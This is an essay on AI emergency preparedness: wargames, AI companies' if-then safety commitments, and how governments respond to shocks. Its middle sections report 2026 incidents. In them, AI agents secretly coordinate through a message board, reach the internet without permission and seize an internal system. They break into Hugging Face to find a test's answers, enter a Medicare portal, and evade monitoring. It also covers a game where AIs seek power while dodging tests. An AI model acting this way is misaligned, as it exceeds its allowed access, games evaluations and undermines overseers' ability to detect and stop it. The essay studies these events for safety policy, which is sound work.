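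The AI Futures Project runs a game in which one player controls the AIs, whose goals may or may not match what their developers intended. In one session, the American government was unusually worried about AI and unusually competent. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, China's government was the worried and competent one, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and influence to bargain with, and the story started only about nine months before superintelligence arrived.

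In that second session, the AIs sought power but observed some ethical limits. American companies' safety tests missed the problem because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which these AIs avoided. The organisers had invented the AIs and their goals, so this is not evidence that current tests would fail. But a company could ask whether its own tests would detect an AI that seeks power without flagrant misbehaviour.

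### Protecting the public or the company

AI companies have also started to rehearse for a disaster, though it is less clear what they are rehearsing. In October 2026, Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months. According to the article, also published as Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), the planning concentrates on educating members of Congress. The executives think regulation can't pass now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians turn to after a disaster.

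An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios in preparedness exercises and said these "are not treated as inevitable". It is unclear from this statement whether the exercises are about politics, security or both. Anthropic declined to comment. *Lídři v oblasti AI čekají na „AIpokalypsu“. Obávají se hněvu veřejnosti*, from the Czech public broadcaster's ČT24, concluded that the companies fear public anger more than the disasters themselves. This goes further than the evidence, since a company could be planning for both and talking to journalists about only one.

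Rehearsing containment requires different people from rehearsing a defence of the company. Engineers and security staff would practise finding a misbehaving model, cutting off its access and warning anyone it might have harmed. For the company's defence, executives, lawyers and lobbyists would practise explaining the disaster and arguing for laws the company could accept, which they might do very well even if the model was still running.

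OpenAI has a containment procedure that it could drill. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a monitoring system that alerts staff when an AI agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. But OpenAI already understood that incident when it made the claim. An unannounced drill with an unfamiliar incident would be a better test, especially of whether staff pause the activity when they are still unsure after 30 minutes.

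Political planning can benefit the public. One criterion for an effective warning shot was that somebody already has a worked-out policy, and members of Congress who understand AI will probably write better laws in an emergency than members who don't. But companies bear only part of the harm, so they will tend to prepare weaker rules than the public would want. Governments would benefit from having their own drafts.

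### Banks and armed forces

Finance ministries are planning exercises that may be more realistic. In October 2026 the G7 finance ministers, meeting in Bangkok, agreed to hold tabletop exercises on cyberattacks that use advanced AI, according to Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama. A Japanese official said the G7 would use the results to test existing procedures and revise its manuals, and that private banks might take part (The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks*).

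The official communiqué was vaguer, mentioning only a discussion of how advanced AI affects cyber risks and how to strengthen collective preparedness. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7* called this a partial confirmation. The G7 already has some experience, since its cyber experts completed a simulation of a large attack across several member countries in May. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reports that officials have not set a date for the new exercises.

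Most exercises about AI have been conversations, but NATO's annual cyber exercise is much more like a drill. About 1,800 people from 29 member states and five partner countries took part in the seven-day 2026 edition. Teams defended simulated versions of their own countries' networks against people playing hackers. Ireland's team of more than 90 included 18 people from the electricity company ESB, who practised protecting a power grid like the one they run. However, The Irish Times' *'There is real pressure'* (2026) found AI "oddly peripheral" to the exercise.

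### What the games can show

Girven, who works on RAND's games, writes that each run adds data and that together the games are becoming an empirical base for understanding how people reason about AI. That is fair for how people reason in a game, but it is much harder to draw conclusions about a real crisis, partly because the organisers decide what happens in the games.

All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted a faster way to identify an attacker, but RAND had written the scenario with a hidden attacker. Forty more runs would produce the same request, but they wouldn't be evidence that hidden attackers are more likely. The scenarios themselves are open to dispute. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet, a technology chief at a security company called the idea "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out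 What Happens*.

Small details can also determine which decision is right. In the invented game, suppose attackers have a 1 per cent chance each day of finding the flaw in the waterworks' software on their own. If the minister keeps quiet for the three weeks until the repair, the chance of an attack is about 19 per cent. Suppose also that a general warning would leak and raise the chance to 30 per cent, however long the repair took, but would let half of the waterworks protect themselves. The expected damage would then be the same as from a 15 per cent chance with no protection, so the minister should issue the warning. But if the organisers had set the repair time at three days, the chance of an attack while the minister kept quiet would be only about 3 per cent, and silence would be better. Players who conclude from the game that it is best to warn people early are therefore relying on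 a repair time that the organisers made up.

Wish lists have a different weakness, since players don't have to pay for what they request. The Robot Insurgency players asked for secure communications, new ways to shut down machines, and backup systems for finance, food and health care, but a real cabinet would have to choose among them. RAND plans to run the scenario again with some of these capabilities already in place to find out which ones help. If it assigned them to groups at random, it could at least learn which ones change players' decisions within the game.

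The organisers also decide what the results were. RAND's analysts select the main issues from their notes. For the 26 economic games, they used an AI tool to combine the notes and then checked its work. The Intelligence Rising findings come from the game's three lead facilitators, who answered an outside expert's questions about games going back almost four years. They probably remember the dramatic games best. They also report that running the games made them much more worried about a race causing a war.

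The facilitators' change of mind may be justified, because much happened in AI during those years. But watching 43 imagined futures may also have influenced them, since Tetlock's experts came to believe more strongly in events they had imagined in detail. One purpose of Intelligence Rising is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so its designers were not neutral about which scenarios to include.

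Players are not always the people who would make the real decisions. In the four Robot Insurgency games, 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. All 11 players in the fourth game came from government, but only 1 of 12 did in the third. Smith and colleagues combine the four games in their findings. It would be useful to know whether officials and analysts wanted different things. If they wanted the same things, the findings may hold for many kinds of people, or the scenario may have left everyone with little choice.

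Who plays matters most when players report a gap. Analysts who can't work out who has the authority to shut down a data centre may just not know the law, but the gap is real if the official who would have to order the shutdown can't work it out. Both kinds of report are easy to check, so games can be valuable for finding questions to investigate even when they are poor evidence for the answers.

The organisers could also make the results easier to judge by defining success beforehand. Howard Foard, who directs exercises at the consulting firm Booz Allen, wants clients to set measurable objectives. In Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, the security researcher Brian Donohue warns that companies without a clear plan "end up just kind of playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons".

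RAND says its games help people make better decisions in a crisis and become better prepared for one. None of the AI programmes described here has published a study that follows its players into a later real event, so nobody knows whether this is true. In 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues described an evaluation of Intelligence Rising's participants as forthcoming, but it aimed to measure the game's effect on them, not how they respond to later events.

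Some officials who played Robot Insurgency in spring 2025 may still have been in government when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview a year later. RAND could compare their response with that of officials it had invited who couldn't make the date. Calendars and emails would show, more reliably than memory, when each official first asked for a briefing, whom they contacted and what they recommended. The two groups might still differ, since keener officials would try harder to attend. Seventeen current and former officials are also too few to reveal any but a very large effect, so RAND would need to include players from its other games.

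## Triggers set in advance at AI companies

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff had to make the kinds of decisions that players argue about in these games. They had written rules for some of these decisions and improvised the rest. OpenAI has since published dates for much of what happened, so outsiders can check whether its advance commitments led to action, and how quickly.

### The parts of an if-then commitment

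A complete if-then commitment has four parts. A threshold describes a dangerous capability, and a test shows whether a model has it. If the model does, the company must have a particular safeguard in place before going further. Finally, somebody has to decide whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguard is good enough.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of danger, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, OpenAI counts a model as High if it can build working attacks on well-defended systems from unknown flaws, or give real help with complex, stealthy break-ins. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended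 target when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's testing combines automated scores with expert judgment. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-6 Astra model scored 100 per cent on a public test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff, makes recommendations to OpenAI's leaders, and a board committee oversees the process.

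OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or what standard a "hardened" system must meet, so two people who agree about every test result could still disagree about whether a model meets the definition of Critical.

How sure the company must be before it acts also matters. When it could avoid a loss many times larger than what it would lose by acting, waiting for proof means acting far too late. Acting once it can't rule out the danger comes much closer to the right time, though the company will also act on more false alarms.

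Many commitments of this kind lack a deadline. If a policy requires a safeguard but sets no time limit, a company complies whether it adds the safeguard in a day or in three months.

### Drills and pauses in the written policies

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, recommended safety drills at least once a year. The drills were meant to build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies and to reveal whether commercial pressure or the company's culture would hinder the response. The second aim was a good one, since a drill may show managers how they behave under commercial pressure.

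When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it appears to have dropped the section on drills. Under the new version, if a model reached Critical, the category for the most dangerous models, OpenAI would halt its further development until it had specified what safeguards such a model needed. But OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection.

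In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause training. In the second version, from October 2024, it also promised to write procedures and run exercises for three kinds of incident: pausing training when a model reached a threshold, responding to a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and dealing with severe ways around a released model's safeguards. This was more specific than OpenAI's promise, because Anthropic named the decisions that staff would practise.

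In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful companies would carry on and set the pace, which could leave the world less safe.

The new condition reflects the earlier point about competition, that a delay prevents less harm if a rival would cause it anyway. But it also makes a pause easy for Anthropic to avoid. Leads in AI are short and hard to measure, and Anthropic judges its own, so it could nearly always conclude that its lead was too small. The condition also makes a pause harder for staff to practise, because the decision depends on what other companies are doing at the time as well as on a test result.

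### The coordination gap

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that these policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how companies, governments and others would respond together if prevention failed. The paper credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with clear internal triggers, but each trigger applies inside one company and usually to one kind of danger. Existing policies don't explain who should do what if, for example, a model copies itself out of a company's control but proves unable to improve itself.

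Companies neglect this work partly because they would pay for it and everyone else would share the benefit. Uncertainty makes the problem worse. Mengesha cites experiments in which players must jointly contribute enough money to avoid a disaster. When they don't know how much is enough, contributions collapse, even among players who understand the stakes and want to avoid the disaster.

Other fields have partial solutions. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so officials don't have to agree on what "serious" means during an incident. Mengesha proposes something similar for AI, a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans for the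 same set of scenarios, including what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans and update the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems that month. Such a plan, if filed beforehand, could have required every company testing models' cyber skills to check within a day whether the agent was its own. OpenAI did not identify the agent as its own until 20 July.

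A defender of the current policies could reply that a registry would fill up with what Lee Clarke calls fantasy documents. To discourage this, Mengesha suggests that companies with good plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and that a company that did nothing when its own trigger was met could forfeit a bond.

The bond would not always improve companies' behaviour. Suppose a company would spend one unit to act on its own trigger and forfeit a bond of three units if it didn't. The company will then act every time the trigger is met, however small the danger. This corrects the incentive to wait if the trigger is a good one, but wastes money if most of its alarms are false and the harm that acting might prevent is small. Companies would also have a reason to file triggers that are very unlikely to be met, so the authority would have to reject weak ones.

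Mengesha accepts that companies will resist giving up their discretion, and that false alarms would create pressure to relax the rules. By the paper's standard, a registry only has to produce better coordination than there is now, not guarantee a good response. That seems achievable, since there was little coordination on 16 July.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI had a written trigger for the first of its three tests that summer. In early August, its evaluations of Astra showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability, and announced this the next day. No outsider could have forced the announcement, because the model was unreleased and the results were internal.

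OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. It also promised to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model.

It is less clear whether this was the action OpenAI had promised. The 2025 framework called for halting development of a Critical model until OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI stopped only some of the work and continued other Astra training while still working out the new requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 18 August a significant number of Astra projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

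On a generous reading, OpenAI kept to the policy. In early August it had only failed to rule out Critical capability, and it had specified the safeguards by the time it formally declared Astra Critical on 1 September. But this reading makes the halt almost impossible to trigger, because a company can always delay the formal decision until the safeguards are ready, even though the model's abilities stay the same.

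OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement, and limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. The company itself decided that the safeguards were sufficient. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Refusals therefore can't be the main protection, and OpenAI also relies on separate systems that detect misuse and monitor high-risk accounts.

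OpenAI was better prepared for High than for Critical. In June 2025, as its models approached High in biology, it announced extra safeguards. By December 2025 it was planning as though each new model might be High in cybersecurity, and it released the first model it treated that way in February 2026. It had defined Critical but did not have the controls ready. In its August post on pacing, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", eleven days after the most serious finding under that framework so far.

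### The signs before Hugging Face

The second test began when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026 while trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. The framework's thresholds did not describe this behaviour. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world, though OpenAI had already received several warnings by then.

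OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the dates. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note asking other agents for a file. Other agents began using the same place as a message board, although they were supposed to be working separately. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour around then.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the cybersecurity test and saw that agents were using a message board. The people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

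OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed a shared internal system. Staff found that agents had taken control of the system, so they shut it down, rebuilt it and removed some of the access the agents had used. The staff leading the response did not know how significant the message board was, although two other groups of colleagues had seen it. Testing resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in.

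The team that saw the message board in May knew that agents were cooperating, and the security staff in July knew that agents had taken over an internal system. Each fact made the other more worrying, but nobody had the job of putting them together. Turner found the same pattern at the Hixon level crossing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. These two failures need different remedies. Better information sharing would have helped on 5 July, but the people who decided on the advice of 27 June had already seen the message board.

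That advice may have been more reasonable than it looks in hindsight, since the staff on call may have seen dozens of odd results from models that the company had deliberately told to hack. Even so, stopping one test for a day does little harm. If a break-in at another company would do 200 times as much harm, staff should stop the test when they think there is more than a 0.5 per cent chance that the test will lead to a break-in.

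OpenAI discovered its role in the break-in indirectly, within days of Hugging Face's announcement. On 17 July, the day after the announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Two days later, OpenAI began stopping the test in response to another internal alert. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had collected, and Hugging Face confirmed that they matched ones it had already replaced. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, ten days after the break-in began.

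Carrying out the shutdown took longer. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models by 23 July, and it stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July it found one more version still running. It is now building a tool to stop tests across the whole company. A drill in June could have shown that it lacked such a tool, without anyone having to predict what the agents would do.

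OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards models for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, 39 days after it learned of its role in the break-in.

OpenAI seems to have had no written trigger that fitted these events. It had a general plan for AI safety incidents, and only afterwards began adding rules on which behaviour staff must report, which teams must respond and who can stop the work. In a July update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) promised a review under the Preparedness Framework, to begin only after the investigation was over.

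Part of the problem was that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses on released products so that it could measure what the models could do. Based on later tests, it believes those safeguards would have prevented the break-in. The research model that did most of the damage was never meant for release. A policy built mainly around release will not cover an incident that happens in testing.

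OpenAI's new 30-minute rule would probably have changed the decision of 27 June, because the responders could not have shown that the alert was false. OpenAI also aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, so a pause should follow within about an hour of detection. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

The rule works only if the monitoring system records what the agents do. In October, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a trial review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

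Most of what outsiders know about the early signs comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood wrote a 91-page analysis of the break-in, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). That period excludes the 27 June decision and most of the 5 July response. An outside review of those two decisions would reveal more about how OpenAI handles a warning than further study of the break-in would.

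### The Medicare portal

In the third case, OpenAI knew what had happened but was slow to tell the people affected. On 18 June, one of its internal agents was researching medical spending when it got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and test runs. It told the Australian agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. (The count is 83 days if both dates are in Australian time, since it was already 19 June there.)

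For about the first 54 of those 83 days, OpenAI apparently didn't know, and only a better monitoring system could have shortened that period. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling the agency, a delay that a written rule could have cut to one day.

OpenAI sent its message at 2.42 am to a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff at the agency found it almost 36 hours later, in a daily check. They confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on 15 September. OpenAI had finished its own response in a way that made it harder for the agency to start responding. A phone call to someone OpenAI already knew in the government would have been faster, and making such contacts is one of the modest benefits of exercises.

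Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said OpenAI had learned that it is better to inform people even when it has only partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not reported it.

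His explanation for the delay is believable, since an early report can be wrong and may cause needless alarm. But anyone with the same skill could enter the portal, and the agency needed only the location of the flaw to protect it. OpenAI could have sent the location in August and explained the agent's behaviour later.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since promised to notify those affected immediately. In September, OpenAI also announced deadlines for telling the public, according to news coverage that an Australian official quoted in one of the released emails. It would disclose incidents within six business days if they were "ready for disclosure" and within twelve if they needed minor investigation. These deadlines are better than none, but OpenAI still decides when an incident is ready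 for disclosure.

### Pauses without a threshold

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. According to its 31 August post, it halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It did so even though it had dropped its pledge to pause five months before it discovered the incidents.

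That is some comfort to people who disliked the new policy, but it doesn't show that the old pledge was unnecessary. A company gives up far less by stopping some tests for a few weeks than by stopping the development of a new model while competitors continue. The pledge mattered most for the decision whether to stop development, which Anthropic did not have to make.

OpenAI stopped work again in September, after a research model in training got limited access to the internet on 20 September. It ended that training run, and by 25 September it had also paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. It resumed training on 1 October, after barring internet access and tightening security.

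Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of the new environment. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. OpenAI described the work on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The exercise tested the barriers realistically and was much more demanding than a discussion of what might go wrong, but it did not drill the staff, who would still have to recognise an escape that got through and agree to stop it.

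At the end of September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI had stressed this quality when describing Astra. In one set of tests modelled on the July break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI was apparently treating the earlier result as a standard for the next model, although it is unclear whether anyone had written the standard down. If OpenAI publishes a standard, outsiders will be able to check whether later models meet it.

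### Commitments, shock or pressure

The companies may have acted because of commitments they had already made, the shock of a real incident, or outside pressure. The table gives the shortest time that, based on the published dates, could have passed between a company having the relevant information and acting on it.

| Event | Written trigger | Action | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra may be Critical | Yes | Some work paused, public told | 1 day |
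| Alert of 27 June about the cyber test | None that fitted | Test stopped | 22 days |
| Link to the Hugging Face break-in | None that fitted | Public told | 1 day |
| Medicare breach recorded | No fixed deadline | Agency told | At least 29 days |
| Research model reaches the internet in September | Unclear | Wider work paused | At most 5 days |

If commitments matter, a company should act when a model crosses a threshold, even if nothing has gone wrong and nobody outside is watching. Astra is the closest example. A test result led to a pause and a public statement within a day, and OpenAI explained both in terms of its framework. But the announcement came 17 days after the Hugging Face disclosure, when OpenAI was already tightening security, so the same result in May might have produced a weaker response. OpenAI had also prepared safeguards for High capability in biology in 2025 without any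 comparable incident, which suggests that the framework can prompt action on its own, although that preparation did not include stopping work on a model.

The training pauses look more like reactions to shock than the result of triggers set in advance. In May, OpenAI saw agents communicate secretly and reach the internet, but it continued training. It paused in July, after agents that behaved the same way broke into another company. In September, OpenAI paused its most advanced work after a much smaller escape, probably because everyone now knew what such an escape could lead to.

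The two alerts about the cyber test are a closer comparison, because both came from security monitoring and staff traced both to the same test. Staff let the test continue after the first alert but began to stop it after the second. OpenAI says there was no sign on 19 July that the alert was connected with Hugging Face, so knowledge of the break-in cannot fully explain the change. The second episode was more serious, since agents had gained control of a group of OpenAI's own computers. Staff had also just read about an AI agent attacking a company they used. The available dates don't show how much each of these two factors contributed to the change.

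A company may also act without a shock. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. Staff had seen the problem in limited use, and no public disaster prompted the pause. OpenAI did this at about the time it was letting the cyber test run, so whether it acts on a warning sign may depend a good deal on which team sees it.

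Outside pressure seems to have affected what OpenAI disclosed more than what it stopped. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in one day after finding out. By then Hugging Face was already investigating and had found traces leading to OpenAI, so OpenAI could not have kept quiet for long. In the Medicare case, where the victim knew nothing, OpenAI took at least 29 days to disclose what had happened. Some of this difference has an innocent explanation, since the company was dealing with one urgent incident in July and sorting through a huge number of old records in August. But a notification rule would be most useful when nobody else knows there is anything to report.

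Another episode supports the same suspicion. On 4 September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a disused German wiki for software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

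Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had written about it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents. It emailed the Australian agency less than a week after the wiki story appeared. The timing suggests that publicity hastened the email, but OpenAI may have been about to send it anyway. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

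The explanations also overlap. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because the Hugging Face incident led it to search old records, and it wrote its new deadlines while journalists and politicians were asking why it had been slow. When the next incident happens, those deadlines will be prior commitments. Similarly, in 1998 a real break-in led the Department of Defense to fix a problem that an exercise had already exposed.

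These cases don't show what rehearsal adds, because OpenAI has confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises but not whether staff had practised any of these decisions. The new rules make a fairer trial possible. OpenAI could replay the records of 27 June, with names and details changed, to on-call staff who don't know it is a drill. It could also mix in harmless alerts from the same month. An outside observer could count how many staff stop the test within the hour, how many also stop the harmless ones, and whether anyone calls the team that saw the message board.

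## Whether governments have plans and use them after a shock

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI decided for itself when to pause, whom to tell and when to start again. A government would need legal powers, and staff who knew how to use them, to order a pause or even to hear promptly about the next break-in. Politicians tend to create such powers soon after something has gone wrong, and what they create depends a good deal on which proposals have already been drafted.

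### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon developed the best-known account of this in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He had spent four years interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. In the textbook version of their job, officials notice a problem and then look for a solution. Kingdon found three processes that ran largely separately:

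- Problems: a disaster or an alarming statistic makes people pay attention to something.
- Proposals: specialists write and refine ideas for years, often before anyone in power wants them.
- Politics: elections, public opinion and interest groups change what leaders are willing to do.

A policy window opens when all three line up. Someone who has been waiting with a proposal, whom Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur, can then present it as the answer to the new problem. The window soon closes because attention moves on, officials change jobs, or people feel they have dealt with the problem by passing something.

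On this account, a shock doesn't lead a government to find the best response. It gives an advantage to whichever plausible response is ready.

ChatGPT created an opportunity for new AI policy when it reached about 100 million users within two months of its release in November 2022. The European Union already had a draft AI law from 2021, which it amended to cover general-purpose models. Governments had no draft treaty ready, and the summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in 2023 produced a non-binding declaration. Several countries also set up AI safety institutes, which need a budget and some staff but no new law.

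Gradual change may never create an opportunity for new policy. In experiments by Rachit Dubey and colleagues, people saw climate change as more urgent when shown whether a lake had frozen each winter than when shown a graph of rising temperatures. A series of AI models, each slightly better than the last, is much more like the temperature graph.

### Shocks that led to treaties and shocks that did not

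On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Hardly any radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left their homes, and the United States overhauled its operator training and emergency planning. Other countries sent observers and revised their procedures. Governments signed no treaty, because the accident had harmed no other country and American regulators could fix the faults they had found.

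A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments had adopted two conventions, one requiring countries to notify others of such accidents and one on sending help. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could produce them quickly because it had both nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was already a member. The drafters could also work from voluntary guidelines that the agency had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985.

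After the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up a body to inspect one another's plants. Operators around the world copied it after Chernobyl.

The size of the shock does not explain these results. The 2011 Fukushima accident has the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the IAEA's scale, yet it led only to a voluntary action plan. But the main conventions already existed by then, so governments had less to add.

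Protecting the ozone layer is the most successful case. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Chemical companies fought regulation for about ten years. In March 1985, governments brought together by the UN's environment programme signed a framework convention. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals. DuPont, the largest producer, dropped its opposition once it expected to sell substitutes.

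Governments have a weaker record after disease outbreaks. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, countries agreed to stricter rules on reporting outbreaks, completing a revision the World Health Organization had been attempting since 1995. Ebola in 2014 led to many calls for better coordination but no new binding agreement. During Covid-19, countries agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty. They adopted it in 2025 without the United States. The treaty has no means of enforcement, and countries put off agreeing on the rules for sharing samples of dangerous viruses.

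Five conditions seem to make an agreement more likely. The table applies them to four of the shocks.

| Shock | Body able to draft a treaty | Cause agreed | Harm across borders | Interests aligned | Text or remedy ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | Little reason to act together | No | No treaty |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Voluntary guidelines | Two conventions in five months |
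| Ozone hole | Yes | Not yet | Yes | Increasingly | Framework convention, likely substitutes | Binding limits in 28 months |
| Covid-19 | Yes | Origin disputed | Yes | No | In part | A weak treaty after more than three years |

The two shocks that quickly led to binding agreements were the ones for which somebody had already prepared a text, as Kingdon would expect. But those shocks also met most of the other conditions, so we can't tell from four famous cases which conditions mattered. It is also hard to judge whether countries' interests were aligned without looking at whether they signed. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had confirmed what was causing the ozone hole, so countries can reach a binding agreement without first agreeing on the cause.

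The AI incidents of 2026 met some of these conditions. OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal and a German wiki, so the harm crossed borders. But Australia learned the cause only because OpenAI reported it, and no international AI body has anything like the IAEA's experts, lawyers and long-standing members. A larger AI disaster would probably lead to national rules well before a treaty.

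### Plans for an AI emergency

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the US federal government could handle three hypothetical emergencies. In the first, an AI system speeds up AI research until its developer loses control of the system. In the second, a foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model. In the third, a company lets anyone download a model, and people remove its safeguards and use it to develop biological weapons.

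For each emergency, the study looked at whether officials would detect the danger, pass the information to someone senior, and respond in time. It found gaps at every stage. In the first scenario, the company's own researchers are the first to realise what is happening. Under the rules of the time, companies had to report the results of formal safety tests, but not a worrying ability that staff noticed during ordinary development. A junior official who heard about it might not know whom to tell, and a senior official might not see why a model that is good at AI research threatens national security.

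Wasil and colleagues recommended regular government interviews with companies' researchers, a hotline staffed by people who would understand the call, and inspectors based inside the companies. They also recommended regular drills and written plans with triggers for activating them. They argued that most of the effort in the second and third scenarios has to go into prevention, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they have spread. The reporting rules they hoped to strengthen soon ended when President Trump revoked the order behind them in January 2025.

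Little had improved a year later. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Governments and companies also lacked a shared view of which warning signs mattered most. The report recommends that governments agree on a definition and that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly.

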